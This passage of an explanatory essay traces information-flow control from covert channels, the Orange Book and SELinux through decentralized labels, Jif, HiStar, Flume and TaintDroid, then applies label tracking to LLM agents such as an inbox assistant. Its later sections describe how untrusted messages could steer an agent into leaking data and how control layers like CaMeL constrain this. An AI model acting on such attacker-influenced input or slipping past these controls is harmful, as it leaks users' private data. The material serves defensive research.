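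At one bit per second, one program can send another a 128-bit key in just over two minutes. Neither program opens a forbidden file, so the reference monitor does not block the transfer.

Closing such a channel completely would require giving each level a fixed share of the machine, needed or not, which would waste much of a very expensive computer. Efficient sharing requires a scheduler that tracks what programs at every level are doing. Schaefer explains that this makes the scheduler a potential channel too, because one program can influence its decisions and another can observe them. Analysis showed that such components could always be exploited this way, even when they worked exactly as specified. A 1979 proposal for the evaluation criteria therefore called for high-security systems to record the use of certain covert channels for later investigation, and acknowledged that removing them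 might make the system run worse.

Because of these findings, researchers began calling their systems "trusted" instead of "secure". They also replaced "security kernel" with "trusted computing base", a looser term that included components such as schedulers. According to Schaefer, this amounted to giving up Anderson's requirement that the mechanism be simple.

Trusted processes also made it harder to prove a system secure. According to Lipner, systems without exceptions were unusable, but the exceptions undermined the soundness of the model. He thinks accepting these limits was probably one reason the evaluation center shifted its attention to C2.

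Covert channels probably did less to keep customers away. Searching for them made the upper evaluation classes more expensive, but Lipner does not mention them when he explains why vendors gave up, and buyers who did not want labels are unlikely to have worried about data leaking through the timing of calculations.

### Did the method fail, or the market?

Lipner concludes that the Orange Book did more harm than good. It set a precedent for government evaluation of commercial products and eventually led to international cooperation on evaluation. It probably also encouraged vendors to include access controls and records of user activity, which are now common, though he leaves open whether they would have done so anyway. But he thinks these benefits were outweighed by the effort that researchers and vendors spent on "blind alleys", including mandatory security and its formal models. By the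 late 1990s, people who searched for flaws in commercial products had shown that evaluated products resisted attack no better than others. In 2014 the American evaluation scheme announced that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost.

Defenders of the Orange Book can answer some of these criticisms. Schaefer, who helped develop it, writes that many researchers considered its principles the soundest then known, and that many of its authors thought they could also guide database and network design. Most of the evidence from attacks comes from ordinary commercial products. About four fifths of all evaluations were at C2 or B1, classes that never required a monitor small enough to analyze. Digital cancelled its system because it did not expect to sell enough of them, so the cancellation is not evidence about whether the design would have kept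 attackers out. An updated SCOMP was still on sale in 2014.

However, that defense is more convincing for small, carefully verified kernels than for the policy they enforced. SIGMA's designers had to relax the rules before anyone used the system, so a lack of buyers was not the only problem. Customers had good reason to avoid a product that blocked ordinary replies, and the market was weak partly because the model did not suit their work. The model could fit better where people did not constantly need to change levels, as on the Pentagon's Multics.

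### Rules for programs instead of people

SELinux is a set of mandatory controls for the Linux operating system. Its main mechanism, *type enforcement*, has spread much further than its multilevel labels, which are optional. Lipner mentions SELinux as a product that might have qualified for B1 and says that such products seemed to be used only in a few national security applications, which may be true of the multilevel labels.

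The US National Security Agency released SELinux in 2000, and it became part of the standard Linux kernel in 2003. Under type enforcement, every process runs in a *domain* and every file or other object has a *type*. Both are just names, and none is higher or lower than another. The policy is a list of what each domain may do to each type, and the kernel refuses everything else. A simplified rule for a web server looks like this:

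```
allow httpd_t httpd_sys_content_t:file { getattr open read };
```

An SELinux policy can let processes in the web server's domain, httpd_t, read files of the type given to web pages. If no rule lets them read files of the password file's type, an attacker who takes over the server can't read that file, even if the server runs as the superuser. Ordinary Unix permissions would not stop a superuser process.

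Type enforcement also handles exceptions more precisely than the Bell–LaPadula model. Suppose a program has to read confidential reports, remove names and publish the rest. A type enforcement policy can allow only that program to both read the type "report" and write the type "published", instead of making it a trusted subject. The program still needs checking, but it can't write anywhere else.

A policy like this has to allow in advance everything that legitimate programs do, but a general-purpose Linux server runs whatever its administrator installs, arranged however the administrator likes. If someone moves a website to an unusual directory, the files there may have the wrong type, and SELinux then blocks the web server from reading them even though the ordinary permissions are correct. The administrator sees the usual "permission denied" error, while the real explanation is in a log that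 many administrators did not know how to read. Running `setenforce 0` gets the site working again because SELinux then logs violations without blocking them.

Many administrators used that command or turned SELinux off completely, and installation guides for other software often told them to do so as a first step. Most of the evidence for this is anecdotal, so it is unclear how common it was. The developers of Fedora, a widely used version of Linux, certainly saw a problem. Their first release with SELinux, in 2004, had a strict policy covering the whole system, and they left SELinux off by default. The next release turned it on with a "targeted" policy, which confined only a limited set of programs, mainly those exposed to the network.

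### Why Android could make it compulsory

Google introduced SELinux on Android phones in stages. In Android 4.3, released in 2013, it only recorded violations, which let developers find gaps in the policy before enforcement could break anything. Later that year, Android 4.4 enforced the rules for a few critical system services. Android 5.0 extended enforcement to the whole system in 2014, and phone makers who wanted Google's certification had to ship their devices with it turned on.

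Type enforcement suits phones much better than servers. A phone's system programs are known before it ships, and they keep their files in fixed places. Google writes the core policy, and phone makers add rules for their own hardware but may not weaken certain prohibitions, which Google's compatibility tests check. If a rule blocks something it should allow, an engineer at Google or the phone maker can correct it in an update for every affected phone. On a Linux server, an administrator who did not write the policy has to deal with the same mistake while trying to finish other work.

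Android phone owners don't see the SELinux policy. They can't switch it off in the settings, and no app asks them to approve a change to it. Developers of ordinary apps don't write SELinux rules either. Their apps run in domains Google has already defined, and most of these apps are subject to the same rules.

Android's SELinux policy needs no decisions from users because it covers matters that engineers can settle in advance for every owner, such as whether an app may change a system file or access hardware directly. Whether Marco may see this quarter's figures depends on Alex's company and on the date, so no phone maker could know the answer. Android leaves such questions to app permissions and the user. A mail app with permission to read the inbox and use the network can therefore send Priya's message to Marco without breaking any SELinux rule.

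## How does decentralized information-flow control let data owners set the rules?

In *decentralized information-flow control*, each person attaches a policy to their own data, and the system enforces that policy on the data and on anything a program derives from it. Priya can therefore decide whether Marco may see her figures. A phone maker can't make that decision, and in the Bell–LaPadula model it would fall to whoever assigns the levels. Decentralized information-flow control builds on a mathematical account of information flow from the 1970s.

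### Which flows a policy can permit

*A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) assigns every object to a security class. An object can be as large as a file or as small as a program variable. The notation A → B means that information in class A may flow into class B, and the operator ⊕ gives the class of any result computed from several inputs. Information flows from one object to another whenever the contents of the first affect the contents of the second, even if no program copies anything.

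In one of Denning's examples, a system holds medical, financial and criminal records. A report that draws on medical and financial records has the class {medical, financial}, and a program may store it only in files whose class includes both marks. Military classification levels fit the same scheme.

Denning argued that any consistent policy of this kind forms a lattice. If a policy lets data flow from variable a to b and from b to c, forbidding a flow from a to c achieves nothing, because a program can copy the data through b. The security class of a combined result must also be at least as restrictive as the class of each input. Otherwise, a program that may not copy a into c could set b to zero and compute c := a + b.

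But the combined class should not be more restrictive than that, because if a and b may each flow into c's class, a program can move them there separately and combine them afterwards. The operator ⊕ is therefore the join.

Denning's model also makes programs easier to check. If information may flow from A to B and from B to C, it may also flow from A to C, so a sequence of steps is secure if each step is secure.

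### Leaks without copying

The statement `b := c` causes an *explicit flow*, because it copies c into b. Denning also described *implicit flows*, which pass through a program's decisions:

```
b := 1
if a = 0 then b := 0
```

Afterwards b is 0 exactly when a is 0, although the program never copied a. If a is not 0, the assignment on the second line doesn't run, but b still reveals that a is not 0.

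An assistant written as ordinary code could leak Priya's figures to Marco in the same way:

```
reply = "Thanks, I'll get back to you."
if sales_rose:
    reply = "Thanks, speak soon!"
send(reply, to=marco)
```

Both sentences are harmless, but if Marco knows the code, he can tell from the wording whether sales rose. The gap in CaMeL's records that Garby and colleagues found was also an implicit flow, but it threatened integrity instead of confidentiality.

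To catch implicit flows, a system must treat everything a program writes inside a conditional as partly derived from the condition. Denning describes a machine designed by Fenton that does this. The machine keeps a security class for the current point in the program, raises it when the program enters a conditional and restores it when the program leaves.

### Noninterference

Judging rules about information flow still requires a goal. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines one called *noninterference*, which holds when nothing one group of users does affects what another group sees.

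To state this exactly, let w be any sequence of commands that users give the system, and let wᵤ be what user u sees after it. Let P_G(w) be the same sequence with every command from group G deleted. Then G does not interfere with group G′ if

wᵤ = P_G(w)ᵤ

for every sequence w and every user u in G′.

In a small test, only Priya's message to Alex changes between runs. Assistant A gives Marco a fixed reply, while assistant B runs the code above.

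| Priya's message | A's reply to Marco | B's reply to Marco |
|---|---|---|
| "Sales rose 12%" | "Thanks, I'll get back to you." | "Thanks, speak soon!" |
| "Sales fell 12%" | "Thanks, I'll get back to you." | "Thanks, I'll get back to you." |
| None | "Thanks, I'll get back to you." | "Thanks, I'll get back to you." |

Assistant B violates noninterference, because deleting Priya's message about rising sales changes what Marco receives. A single difference is enough to disprove it. Three matching runs don't prove that assistant A satisfies noninterference, because the definition covers every possible sequence of commands.

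Noninterference avoids the weakness that McLean exposed with System Z, which satisfied the Bell–LaPadula definition by lowering every label before granting a request. Noninterference doesn't depend on labels. If something Priya did changes Marco's screen, the system violates noninterference. The definition also covers less obvious signals, such as whether a file exists. In Goguen and Meseguer's example, nobody may influence a particular user through a certain file. If the file did not exist at the start, the system must always tell that user that it doesn't exist, even after someone has created it.

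However, many useful programs can't meet this standard. A login program has to respond differently to right and wrong passwords, so its answers depend on secret data. Earlier designers used trusted processes for such cases. Goguen and Meseguer thought letting a subsystem perform arbitrary actions was unnecessarily dangerous, and wanted designers to state precisely what each subsystem may do.

### Labels that name their owners

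Myers and Liskov (1997), in *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control*, limited these exceptions by recording whose data each one may release. They had in mind programs downloaded from the internet, whose users and suppliers distrust each other and share no security officer.

In their model, a label is a set of policies. Each policy names an owner and the readers that owner allows. The label

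{o₁: r₁, r₂; o₂: r₂, r₃}

contains one policy from o₁ and another from o₂. Only r₂ may read the data, because only r₂ appears in both lists. When a program combines data from several sources, the result keeps all of their policies.

Any program may make a label stricter by removing readers or adding a policy. But a program needs the authority of a policy's owner to make the label less strict by adding a reader to that policy or removing it.

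The model can let a program read and compute with a secret that none of the program's users may see, as long as the result keeps the secret's label. The system compares the label with the list of permitted readers when data leaves through an *output channel*, such as a screen, a printer or an outgoing email. Alex's assistant could therefore open every message in the inbox, and the system would check each reply when the assistant tried to send it.

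### Priya adds a reader

Suppose the two messages and the reply that draws on both have these labels:

- **Priya's message:** {Priya: Priya, Alex}
- **Marco's message:** {Marco: Marco, Alex}
- **The reply:** {Priya: Priya, Alex; Marco: Marco, Alex}

Only Alex appears in both policies, so only Alex may read the reply, as in the simpler calculation with reader sets. But the label now also shows who could change that. Marco appears in his own policy and not in Priya's, so only Priya's consent is missing. If she adds him, the label becomes

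{Priya: Priya, Alex, Marco; Marco: Marco, Alex}

and the permitted readers become {Alex, Marco}. The assistant can then send the reply to Marco. A label that stored only the combined result, {Alex}, would not show whose permission the assistant needed.

Priya can also give narrow consent, because relaxing a label creates a copy with the new label and leaves the original unchanged. She could let Marco read one reply that says the quarter went well, but not her message with the figures.

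Under the fixed levels of the Bell–LaPadula model, only a trusted subject could have sent that reply, and it could have released anyone's data. Under decentralized control, a program that acts for Priya can relax only Priya's policies, so a mistake in it can't expose what Marco wrote.

Policies can also name groups and roles. Priya might allow "finance" to read her message, and anyone with the right to *act for* that group could then read it. If someone joins the finance group later, nobody has to relabel the message.

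These labels also stop Alex from choosing to forward Priya's message, which ordinary email allows. Alex is a reader of the message but not its owner, so the assistant can't send the figures to Marco even if Alex explicitly approves. Priya could grant Alex the right to act for her, but in the basic model this would give Alex all her powers over all her data. The company would have to decide for itself whether to grant such broad authority or use labels that make the recipient of an email its owner, since the model enforces either choice.

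### A tax form with two owners

Relaxing a confidentiality policy is called *declassification*. In *Protecting Privacy Using the Decentralized Label Model* (2000), Myers and Liskov give the example of Bob, who wants to prepare his tax return with a program called WebTax but doesn't trust it to keep his income secret. Preparer, the firm behind WebTax, doesn't want Bob to obtain its database, which might contain secret methods for reducing tax.

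Bob's data has the label {Bob: Bob}, and the database has the label {Preparer: Preparer}. WebTax's intermediate results draw on both, so their label is

{Bob: Bob; Preparer: Preparer}.

Neither Bob nor Preparer may read them. When the tax form is finished, a small part of WebTax uses Preparer's authority to remove Preparer's policy. The form's label is then {Bob: Bob}, so Bob can read the form. WebTax can't remove Bob's policy, so it can't send his income to an outside address even if its programmers wanted it to.

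The finished form still reveals something about the database. Bob might work out some of Preparer's methods by submitting many invented incomes. Myers and Liskov suggest that this would not matter if Preparer charged more for each form than the leaked information was worth. The model lets only Preparer decide whether to release the information, but it can't check whether the decision is wise.

The example also assumes that WebTax runs on a computer that both parties trust. If Bob controlled the machine completely, he could copy the database directly.

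### When an attacker chooses what to release

Even if only the owner's program can declassify data, an attacker may be able to influence what that program does. Suppose Priya authorizes a small program to release summaries of her figures, and Alex's assistant can call it. Both of these uses are dangerous:

```
# Marco influences when the program releases something
if asks_for_summary(marco_message):
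    release(summary, to=marco)

# Marco influences what the program releases
release(find_file(marco_message), to=marco)
```

Each call has the right authority, so an ownership check would allow both. The release program then becomes a confused deputy, because it uses Priya's authority for a choice Marco made.

*Robust declassification* requires that an attacker can't influence what a program releases or when. An attacker who can tamper with untrusted input should learn no more than one who can only watch the program run.

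A system can check this with integrity labels. In Myers and Liskov's version, a label such as {Priya: Priya, Alex} on a piece of data is Priya's guarantee that only she and Alex have influenced it. Before declassifying data, the system can require such a guarantee for both the data and the condition that triggered the release. Both calls above would then fail, because each depends on Marco's message.

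Applied strictly, this requirement also blocks legitimate requests. A person who types a password guess into a login program influences which comparison result the program reveals. The programmer therefore has to *endorse* the guess first, which means raising its integrity label and taking responsibility for it. Endorsing a password guess is reasonable because the program reveals only whether the guess was right. For an open-ended question from Marco, Alex would have to read the question and the proposed answer, and the protection would depend on how carefully Alex read them.

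### Labels that a compiler checks

Myers and Liskov built their model into Jif, an extension of the programming language Java. Programmers add labels to the types of variables. For example, a variable of type `int{p: p}` holds a whole number that p owns and only p may read. The *compiler*, which translates programs into a form the machine can run, rejects any program in which data could flow somewhere its label forbids.

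The compiler checks labels before the program runs because a check during the run can itself leak information. Suppose a monitor stops the program whenever it is about to make a forbidden assignment inside a conditional. An observer can then tell whether the condition was true by seeing whether the program stops. The compiler avoids this leak because it examines both branches without knowing which one the program will take.

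Their example is a password checker, which looks roughly like this:

```
match = false
for entry in passwords:
    if entry.name == user and entry.password == guess:
        match = true
return declassify(match)
```

The constant `true` isn't secret, but the program assigns it to `match` only if a stored password equals the guess, so `match` reveals something about the stored passwords. The compiler therefore gives `match` a label that includes the policy of the password file's owner. The compiler would not let the program return the answer to an ordinary user without the declassification in the last line. The programmer has to request that declassification explicitly, and it works only if the code has the authority of the file's owner.

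The rest of the checker doesn't need that authority. If it called a faulty helper procedure that copied a stored password into a public log, the program would not compile. The declassified answer still reveals a little about the file, so someone who could try every possible password would eventually learn the right one. The programmer judged it acceptable to reveal one yes-or-no answer per guess.

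The compiler's checks add nothing to a program's running time or memory use, because most labels don't have to exist while it runs. Declassification requires a check on the program's authority, but Myers and Liskov expected programs to declassify data rarely. Some data does need labels while the program runs. A bank's program, for example, can't list in advance the owner of every account that customers will open. The main burden is on programmers, who have to write applications in Jif and annotate them. The compiler reduces this work by inferring the labels of local variables.

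Jif does not protect against every covert channel, and its guarantee depends on the compiler and the machine working correctly.

Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) apply the language-based approach to agents in *Language-Based Agent Control*. A model writes its actions as small Haskell programs, and a type checker rejects unsafe ones before they run. They handle information flow with an unmodified Haskell library, LIO. Unlike CaMeL's planner, the model can look at a result and write another program, which must obey the same policy or a stricter one. They report that their system completed more AgentDojo tasks than CaMeL.

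### Labels that processes carry

Operating systems can enforce similar rules on programs in any language by labeling whole processes and files and controlling what passes between them. Asbestos and HiStar were new operating systems built around this idea, while Flume added it to Linux and OpenBSD.

*Making Information Flow Explicit in HiStar* (Zeldovich, Boyd-Wickizer and colleagues, 2006) introduced the HiStar operating system. A 2011 version of the paper uses HiStar to confine the virus scanner ClamAV. The scanner has to read every private file on a computer, and its more than 40,000 lines of code have contained security flaws. On Linux, an attacker who took over the scanner could send the files out directly, or save them in a shared temporary folder where the program that downloads virus updates could pick them up and transmit them.

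In HiStar, the user's files carry a secrecy mark. The scanner must take on the same mark before reading them, and from then on it can't send anything to the network or to the update program. In this setup, only wrap, a separate 110-line program, has the right to remove the mark. It collects the scanner's result and displays it to the user. As long as wrap is correct, a hostile scanner can't leak the files.

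How a process acquires a mark also matters. In *Information Flow Control for Standard OS Abstractions* (2007), Krohn, Yip and colleagues point out that implicit label changes are covert channels. Suppose a process's label rises automatically when a secret message arrives, and two helper processes normally report to a public program. A process that holds a secret can send a message to one of the helpers. That helper's label rises, the system blocks its next report, and the missing report reveals to the public program which helper received the message. HiStar and Flume close this channel by requiring each process to request any change to its own label.

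### What Flume cost a working website

Krohn and colleagues built Flume because new operating systems don't automatically benefit from improvements to Linux. Flume marks data with *tags*, and each tag t comes with two rights. The right t⁺ lets a process add the tag to its label and so read the data, and t⁻ lets it remove the tag and release what it has read.

Suppose Bob downloads a text editor that he doesn't trust. He creates a tag b for his private files, gives everyone b⁺ and keeps b⁻ for one trusted program. The editor can open his files, but while b is in its label it can't post them on the internet or save them in a public file. If Bob withholds b⁺ as well, other programs can't read the files at all. This is stronger protection because a program that has never had the data can't leak it through timing or any other covert channel.

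To test Flume on real software, Krohn and colleagues adapted the wiki program MoinMoin, whose rules about who could read which page were part of its 91,000 lines of code. The researchers moved those rules into a separate module of about 1,000 lines and changed about 1,000 lines of the original code. After that, only mistakes in the small module could break the access rules, as long as Flume and the operating system worked correctly. The change also closed at least three existing security holes.

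The adapted wiki ran 43 percent slower for reading pages and 34 percent slower for editing them. Krohn and colleagues attribute most of the slowdown to Flume running as an ordinary program outside the kernel, which means a confined process must go through Flume's reference monitor for most system operations. They expected the speed to be adequate for many websites. Flume also has a much larger trusted computing base than Asbestos or HiStar because it includes Linux, so a Linux flaw that gives an attacker superuser rights defeats Flume.

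Labels on whole processes are less precise than Jif's labels on variables. If Alex's assistant were one Flume process with tags for both Priya's and Marco's messages, everything it wrote would carry both tags. A Jif program could keep the messages in separate variables of the same process, and the compiler could verify that a reply to Marco never depended on Priya's messages.

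## Why did information-flow control stay mostly in research?

Most of the people who adapted real programs to HiStar and Flume had built those systems themselves. Sabelfeld and Myers surveyed about 150 papers on information flow in 2003 and found that the research had little effect on commercial systems. A year later, Steve Zdancewic wrote in *Challenges for Information-Flow Security* that information-flow mechanisms "have not been widely (or even narrowly!) used", a remark that Askarov and Sabelfeld quoted in *Security-Typed Languages for Implementation of Cryptographic Protocols* (2005).

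One possible reason is that researchers worked with toy programming languages. Smith, in *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis*, thinks this slowed adoption somewhat but can't be the main cause. Jif and Flow Caml, a similar extension of the language Caml, were mature implementations of full languages, but few programmers used them.

### Sixty hours in Java, 150 more in Jif

Askarov, then a graduate student, measured the work involved by writing a poker game for two players who don't trust each other and have no independent dealer. Each player secretly shuffles the deck, and the program encrypts the cards. After the game, the players reveal their keys and shuffles so each can check whether the other cheated.

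He first wrote the game in ordinary Java, which took about 60 hours. Converting it to Jif took another 150, and making the two players run as separate processes took 80 more. These figures leave out the time he spent learning Jif. The finished program had about 4,500 lines and was the largest at the time in any language with security labels. The largest earlier one that Askarov and Sabelfeld knew of had 800 lines.

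The conversion took two and a half times as long as writing the original. This is one programmer's experience with one program, and some of the techniques he worked out would save time on the next one. But programmers have the most reason to spend this extra time on cryptographic software.

Much of the work came from labels spreading through the program. Once a variable has a label, the procedures that use it need labels too, including one for their side effects and one for what a caller can learn from how they end. For example, dividing by a secret number causes an error if the number is zero, so the error reveals that the secret is zero. Jif therefore makes the programmer handle every possible error, even those that other code already rules out. To change the label of an array, the programmer has to copy it element by element. Jif also lacked good debugging tools, so programmers had to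 look for ordinary mistakes in the Java version of the program.

Java's standard libraries had no labels. Jif programmers could still use the libraries by writing a *signature* for each procedure, which declares how information flows through it. The compiler trusts the signature without examining the library. Jif's own signature for Java's array-copying procedure wrongly implied that the procedure had no side effects, so the compiler accepted a program that copied a secret array into a public one.

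The effort had some benefit, because Jif revealed several places where errors in the Java version could leak information about secret values. But Askarov and Sabelfeld didn't find an obvious way to exploit these leaks.

### An email client and a voting system

*From Languages to Systems* (2006) describes JPmail, an email client written in Jif, a security-typed language. Its developers present it as the first real-world application in such a language. They found that Jif's basic features weren't enough to enforce realistic policies, so they had to add tools, services and language extensions.

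One reason is that Jif's compiler works best when the programmer knows the labels in advance, but an email client's programmer can't know who will write to a user or who may read those messages. Sabelfeld and Myers had pointed out the same difficulty with files, whose permissions can change while a program is running. In *SIF*, a 2007 paper on web applications, Chong, Vikram and Myers let users state some of their requirements while the application runs, in addition to the policies that programmers write into the code.

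Researchers at Cornell also used Jif to write most of Civitas, an electronic voting system published in 2008. A voting system has to keep each vote secret and still publish a total that depends on every vote, so it can't satisfy noninterference.

### Labels that creep upward

Programmers can avoid most annotations if the system assigns labels while the program runs. But this causes *label creep*, in which data gradually acquire more restrictive labels than they need. Suppose a mail program contains these lines:

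```
if "sales" in priya_message:
    folder = "finance"
write_log("finished sorting")
```

The program writes the same log entry whatever Priya wrote, so the entry reveals nothing about her message. A compiler can verify this by checking both paths through the program. A monitor that follows a single run can't check the other path, so to be safe it has to treat everything after the test as derived from Priya's message, including the log entry and anything another program later computes from it.

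Sabelfeld and Myers conclude that label creep, in which data ends up labeled as more sensitive than it is, made these systems too restrictive for general use. Designers had to either ask programmers for annotations or accept this overlabeling. Flume and HiStar need few changes to a program's code, but they label whole processes, which is less precise.

Compilers also reject some harmless programs. A typical label checker rejects a program that sets a public variable to 5 if secret sales figures rose and also to 5 if they fell, because each assignment is in a branch that depends on a secret. No checker that catches every leak can avoid all such mistakes, because whether an arbitrary program leaks is undecidable.

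### Fourteen exceptions in a poker game

Even a perfect checker would reject programs that have to violate noninterference, as login programs do. Smith gives the further example of a census, which collects private answers to publish statistics based on them. Encryption also violates noninterference because the encrypted text depends on the original, even though nobody without the key can practically recover the original.

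Jif allows such releases through explicit declassification. The poker program needed it in 14 places:

| What the program released | Places | Why the release was acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| A public signing key and a public encryption setting | 2 | They were never secret, but the program stored them with secret data |
| Signatures and encrypted data | 8 | The cryptography hides the secret inputs |
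| Whether a player had drawn a card successfully | 1 | It replaced a detailed error report that could reveal more |
| A player's encryption key and secret shuffle | 3 | The game was over, and the opponent needed them to check for cheating |

The last group is safe only after the game, because releasing a key earlier would expose that player's cards. Jif could check who had authorized a release but not when it happened. Askarov and Sabelfeld added a check that stops the program if it tries to continue the game after releasing the keys. This check happens at run time, so the compiler can't guarantee that the program will never try this.

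They also show how to avoid declassifying the public signing key by writing a library signature that declares it public from the start. They acknowledge that this only hides the flow from Jif. A programmer who wanted fewer warnings could hide flows of real secrets the same way.

The labels are still useful despite these exceptions, because they let a reviewer concentrate on 14 places and any signatures the program relies on, instead of looking for leaks in all 4,500 lines. This helps a company review its own software, but Smith notes that it helps much less with a downloaded program that may be hostile. The user usually can't inspect the source code, and can't trust declassifications that an attacker may have written.

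Researchers proposed many ways to define acceptable releases, which also made it harder to choose a system. *Prudent Design Principles for Information Flow Control* (Bastys, Piessens and Sabelfeld, 2018) described a "bewildering breed" of concepts, policies and enforcement mechanisms. A designer had to decide what security should mean for an application before choosing a tool to enforce it.

### Leaks that the compiler ignores

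A program can reveal a secret by how long it runs, or by whether it finishes at all. Smith describes a program that took twice as long on a test machine when the secret was zero, even though it does the same amount of work whether or not the secret is zero. When the secret was zero, the program kept switching between two arrays that competed for space in the processor's *cache*, a small, fast memory. Otherwise it used a single array that could stay in the cache. A compiler can prevent this leak only if it takes these hardware details into account.

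Timing matters even more when several parts of a program run at once. If a secret delays one part, it can change which part writes last to a shared public variable, and therefore the variable's final value. Early label checkers for such programs banned any loop whose condition depended on a secret, which made useful programs hard to write. Later ones allowed those loops but forbade assignments to public variables after them.

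These leaks weakened the case for accepting the other drawbacks, because a company that annotated its whole program would still not have a guarantee against every leak. They probably didn't discourage many programmers on their own, since Jif leaves timing out of its guarantee and ordinary software has the same leaks.

### Labels that stop at the next program

Labels protect data only if every program that handles it respects them. If Alex's mail client were written in Jif, it could enforce Priya's policy on her message. But once Alex saved the message as an ordinary file, an unmodified text editor could open it and send the contents to Marco. For full protection, Priya's mail program would have to attach a label that the mail servers preserve and all of Alex's programs respect. The first company to add labels would therefore do most of the work but get only part of the benefit.

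A system like HiStar can enforce labels on every program on one computer, but somebody has to build and maintain it. A US research grant summary on Grantome describes adding information-flow control to existing operating systems as a long and difficult process that often can't keep up with changes in commercial software. Flume avoided replacing Linux, but it made the researchers' wiki at least a third slower, and other computers still wouldn't enforce its labels.

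### One mark for untrusted input

Simpler forms of flow tracking did spread. Instead of a full set of labels, *taint tracking* marks data from certain sources and reports or blocks its use in certain places. Perl, a language that many early websites used, has offered it as an option since about 1990. In taint mode, Perl marks data that comes from outside the program, such as text that a visitor enters on a web page, and stops the program if it tries to use the data in a dangerous operation. In simplified form:

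```
$name = param("name");
system("ls $name");        # Perl stops the program here

if ($name =~ /^(\w+)$/) {
    system("ls $1");       # allowed
}
```

The first `system` command is dangerous because a visitor could enter a file name followed by another command, such as one that deletes files. The second `system` command runs only if every character in the name is a letter, digit or underscore. Perl removes the mark from text that a program extracts with a pattern match, on the assumption that the programmer chose the pattern to check the text. Endorsement, the counterpart of declassification, is therefore part of the input checking that careful programmers already do.

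Perl's designers gave up a lot to make taint mode this convenient. Perl marks all tainted data the same way, so it doesn't record who supplied the data. A pattern that accepts any text removes the mark without checking anything. According to Perl's documentation, if a program uses tainted input to choose between two fixed values, the result is not tainted, so an attacker can influence the result without Perl marking it.

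Perl's taint mode protects integrity but doesn't protect confidentiality. Zdancewic's *Information-flow Security* uses Perl as an example of protecting data against tampering. Taint mode would not stop a program from printing Priya's figures on a public web page, because Perl doesn't treat the figures as secret or check what the program prints.

### Finding mistakes instead of proving their absence

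Programmers can also use an analysis tool to look for dangerous flows before running a program. They or the tool's makers list *sources*, where untrusted data enters, and *sinks*, where it could do harm. The tool then searches for paths from sources to sinks that don't pass through an approved check. A typical path leads from a web form to a database command, which an attacker's text could change.

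In 2005, Benjamin Livshits and Monica Lam of Stanford used this method on nine large Java programs. Their tool reported 41 possible flaws, of which 29 were real. GitHub's CodeQL, which many software projects use to check their code, applies the same idea.

These tools need far fewer annotations than Jif because one description of a popular library serves every program that uses it. But they aren't guaranteed to find every flaw, because they usually ignore implicit flows and can miss paths through code they can't analyze. A developer can still fix the 29 flaws they find, whereas a Jif program doesn't compile until all of it passes the checker.

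Smith also mentions a system by Newsome and Song that tracks tainted data in running programs to detect *worms*, programs that spread by attacking other computers. The system doesn't need a program's source code, but it slows programs down considerably because it follows every instruction.

### Following a location through a phone

TaintDroid, which William Enck and colleagues published in 2010, applied taint tracking to confidentiality. It modified Android to follow private data through ordinary apps without requiring developers to change them.

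At the time, Android apps ran in an interpreter, which carried out their instructions one at a time. TaintDroid changed the interpreter to store 32 bits beside each variable, each marking one kind of private data, such as the phone's location or the address book. When an app combined two values, the result received the marks of both. If marked data reached the network, TaintDroid recorded what the app was sending and where, and could notify the user.

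TaintDroid kept one set of marks for each array, file and message between apps, because tracking every byte separately would have been too slow. Its interpreter couldn't track data inside compiled libraries, so it relied on prepared rules for Android's own libraries and didn't let apps load others. With these shortcuts, TaintDroid slowed a demanding processor test by 14 percent.

Enck and colleagues ran 30 popular apps under TaintDroid and found 68 cases of possible misuse of private information across 20 of them. Half of the apps sent the user's location to advertising servers. TaintDroid could detect that a location had left the phone but not whether the user would have agreed to send it, so the researchers had to judge which transmissions were misuse.

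The shortcuts also led to label creep. A phone's subscriber number includes codes for its country and network, which Android uses in many routine settings. When the researchers labeled this number as private, the label spread to almost everything on the phone. Labels work best for data that few other parts of the system need.

TaintDroid doesn't track implicit flows, so a developer who knew this could hide a leak. For example, an app could test each digit of the phone number and output the matching digit from its own code, which would produce a copy with no mark. TaintDroid was good at exposing apps whose developers hadn't tried to avoid it, but it couldn't confine a hostile app as HiStar was meant to.

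### Did nobody want to pay for confidentiality?

Perhaps the full technique worked well enough, but customers didn't value what it protected. TaintDroid's results give this explanation some support. Developers could earn money from free apps by sending users' locations to advertisers, while users lost privacy and usually couldn't see it happening. These developers had no reason to spend hours adding labels that would block those transmissions.

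TaintDroid protected confidentiality, needed no annotations and added only moderate overhead, yet Google didn't make it part of standard Android. It remained a research system that users had to install in place of their phone's normal software, and it depended on an interpreter that Google replaced in Android 5.0. Google also had a technical reason not to rely on it, since hostile developers could have adapted their apps to exploit gaps in its tracking.

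Weak demand doesn't fit as an explanation for organizations that cared about secrecy. Companies bought encryption, firewalls and access controls to protect confidential data. The US military paid for multilevel systems, and its message system still needed exceptions before officers could use it. Stronger demand would have brought funding for better libraries and debugging tools, but a census office would still have had to decide which statistics it could safely publish.

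Taint tracking spread where it required little work from developers and found flaws they already wanted to fix. Its success shows that developers were willing to track information flow if they didn't have to label the whole program first. Most of the flaws it found threatened integrity, however, so its success doesn't show how much work developers would have done to protect confidentiality.

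## How can labels be tracked through a language model?

TaintDroid could track location data through a phone app because each instruction had known inputs. If an instruction added two numbers, the result depended only on those numbers, so it got only their labels. A language model computes each output token from everything in its context, so the same method would give every output token all the labels in the context.

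The only label certain to be safe for a model's output is therefore the join of the labels on everything in its context. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, recognize this as the old problem of label creep. Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, call it taint explosion. They add that searching for inputs with no influence at all would either mark nearly everything as influential or take far too long to compute.

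### The inbox agent runs out of recipients

Suppose Alex's assistant has one context and the application keeps one label for it, as in an agent that Costa and colleagues describe. The context starts out public and trusted. Whenever a message arrives, the application joins the message's label with the context's label, and everything the model writes afterwards gets the resulting label.

| Step | What enters the context | Who may read the output | Integrity |
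|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alex's request to answer the mail | Anyone | Trusted |
| 2 | Marco's question about a meeting room | Alex, Marco | Untrusted |
| 3 | The assistant's reply, "Room 4", which it sends to Marco | Alex, Marco | Untrusted |
| 4 | Priya's message with the sales figures | Alex | Untrusted |
| 5 | A public page with the office opening hours | Alex | Untrusted |
| 6 | Marco's second message, "Which room was it again?" | Alex | Untrusted |

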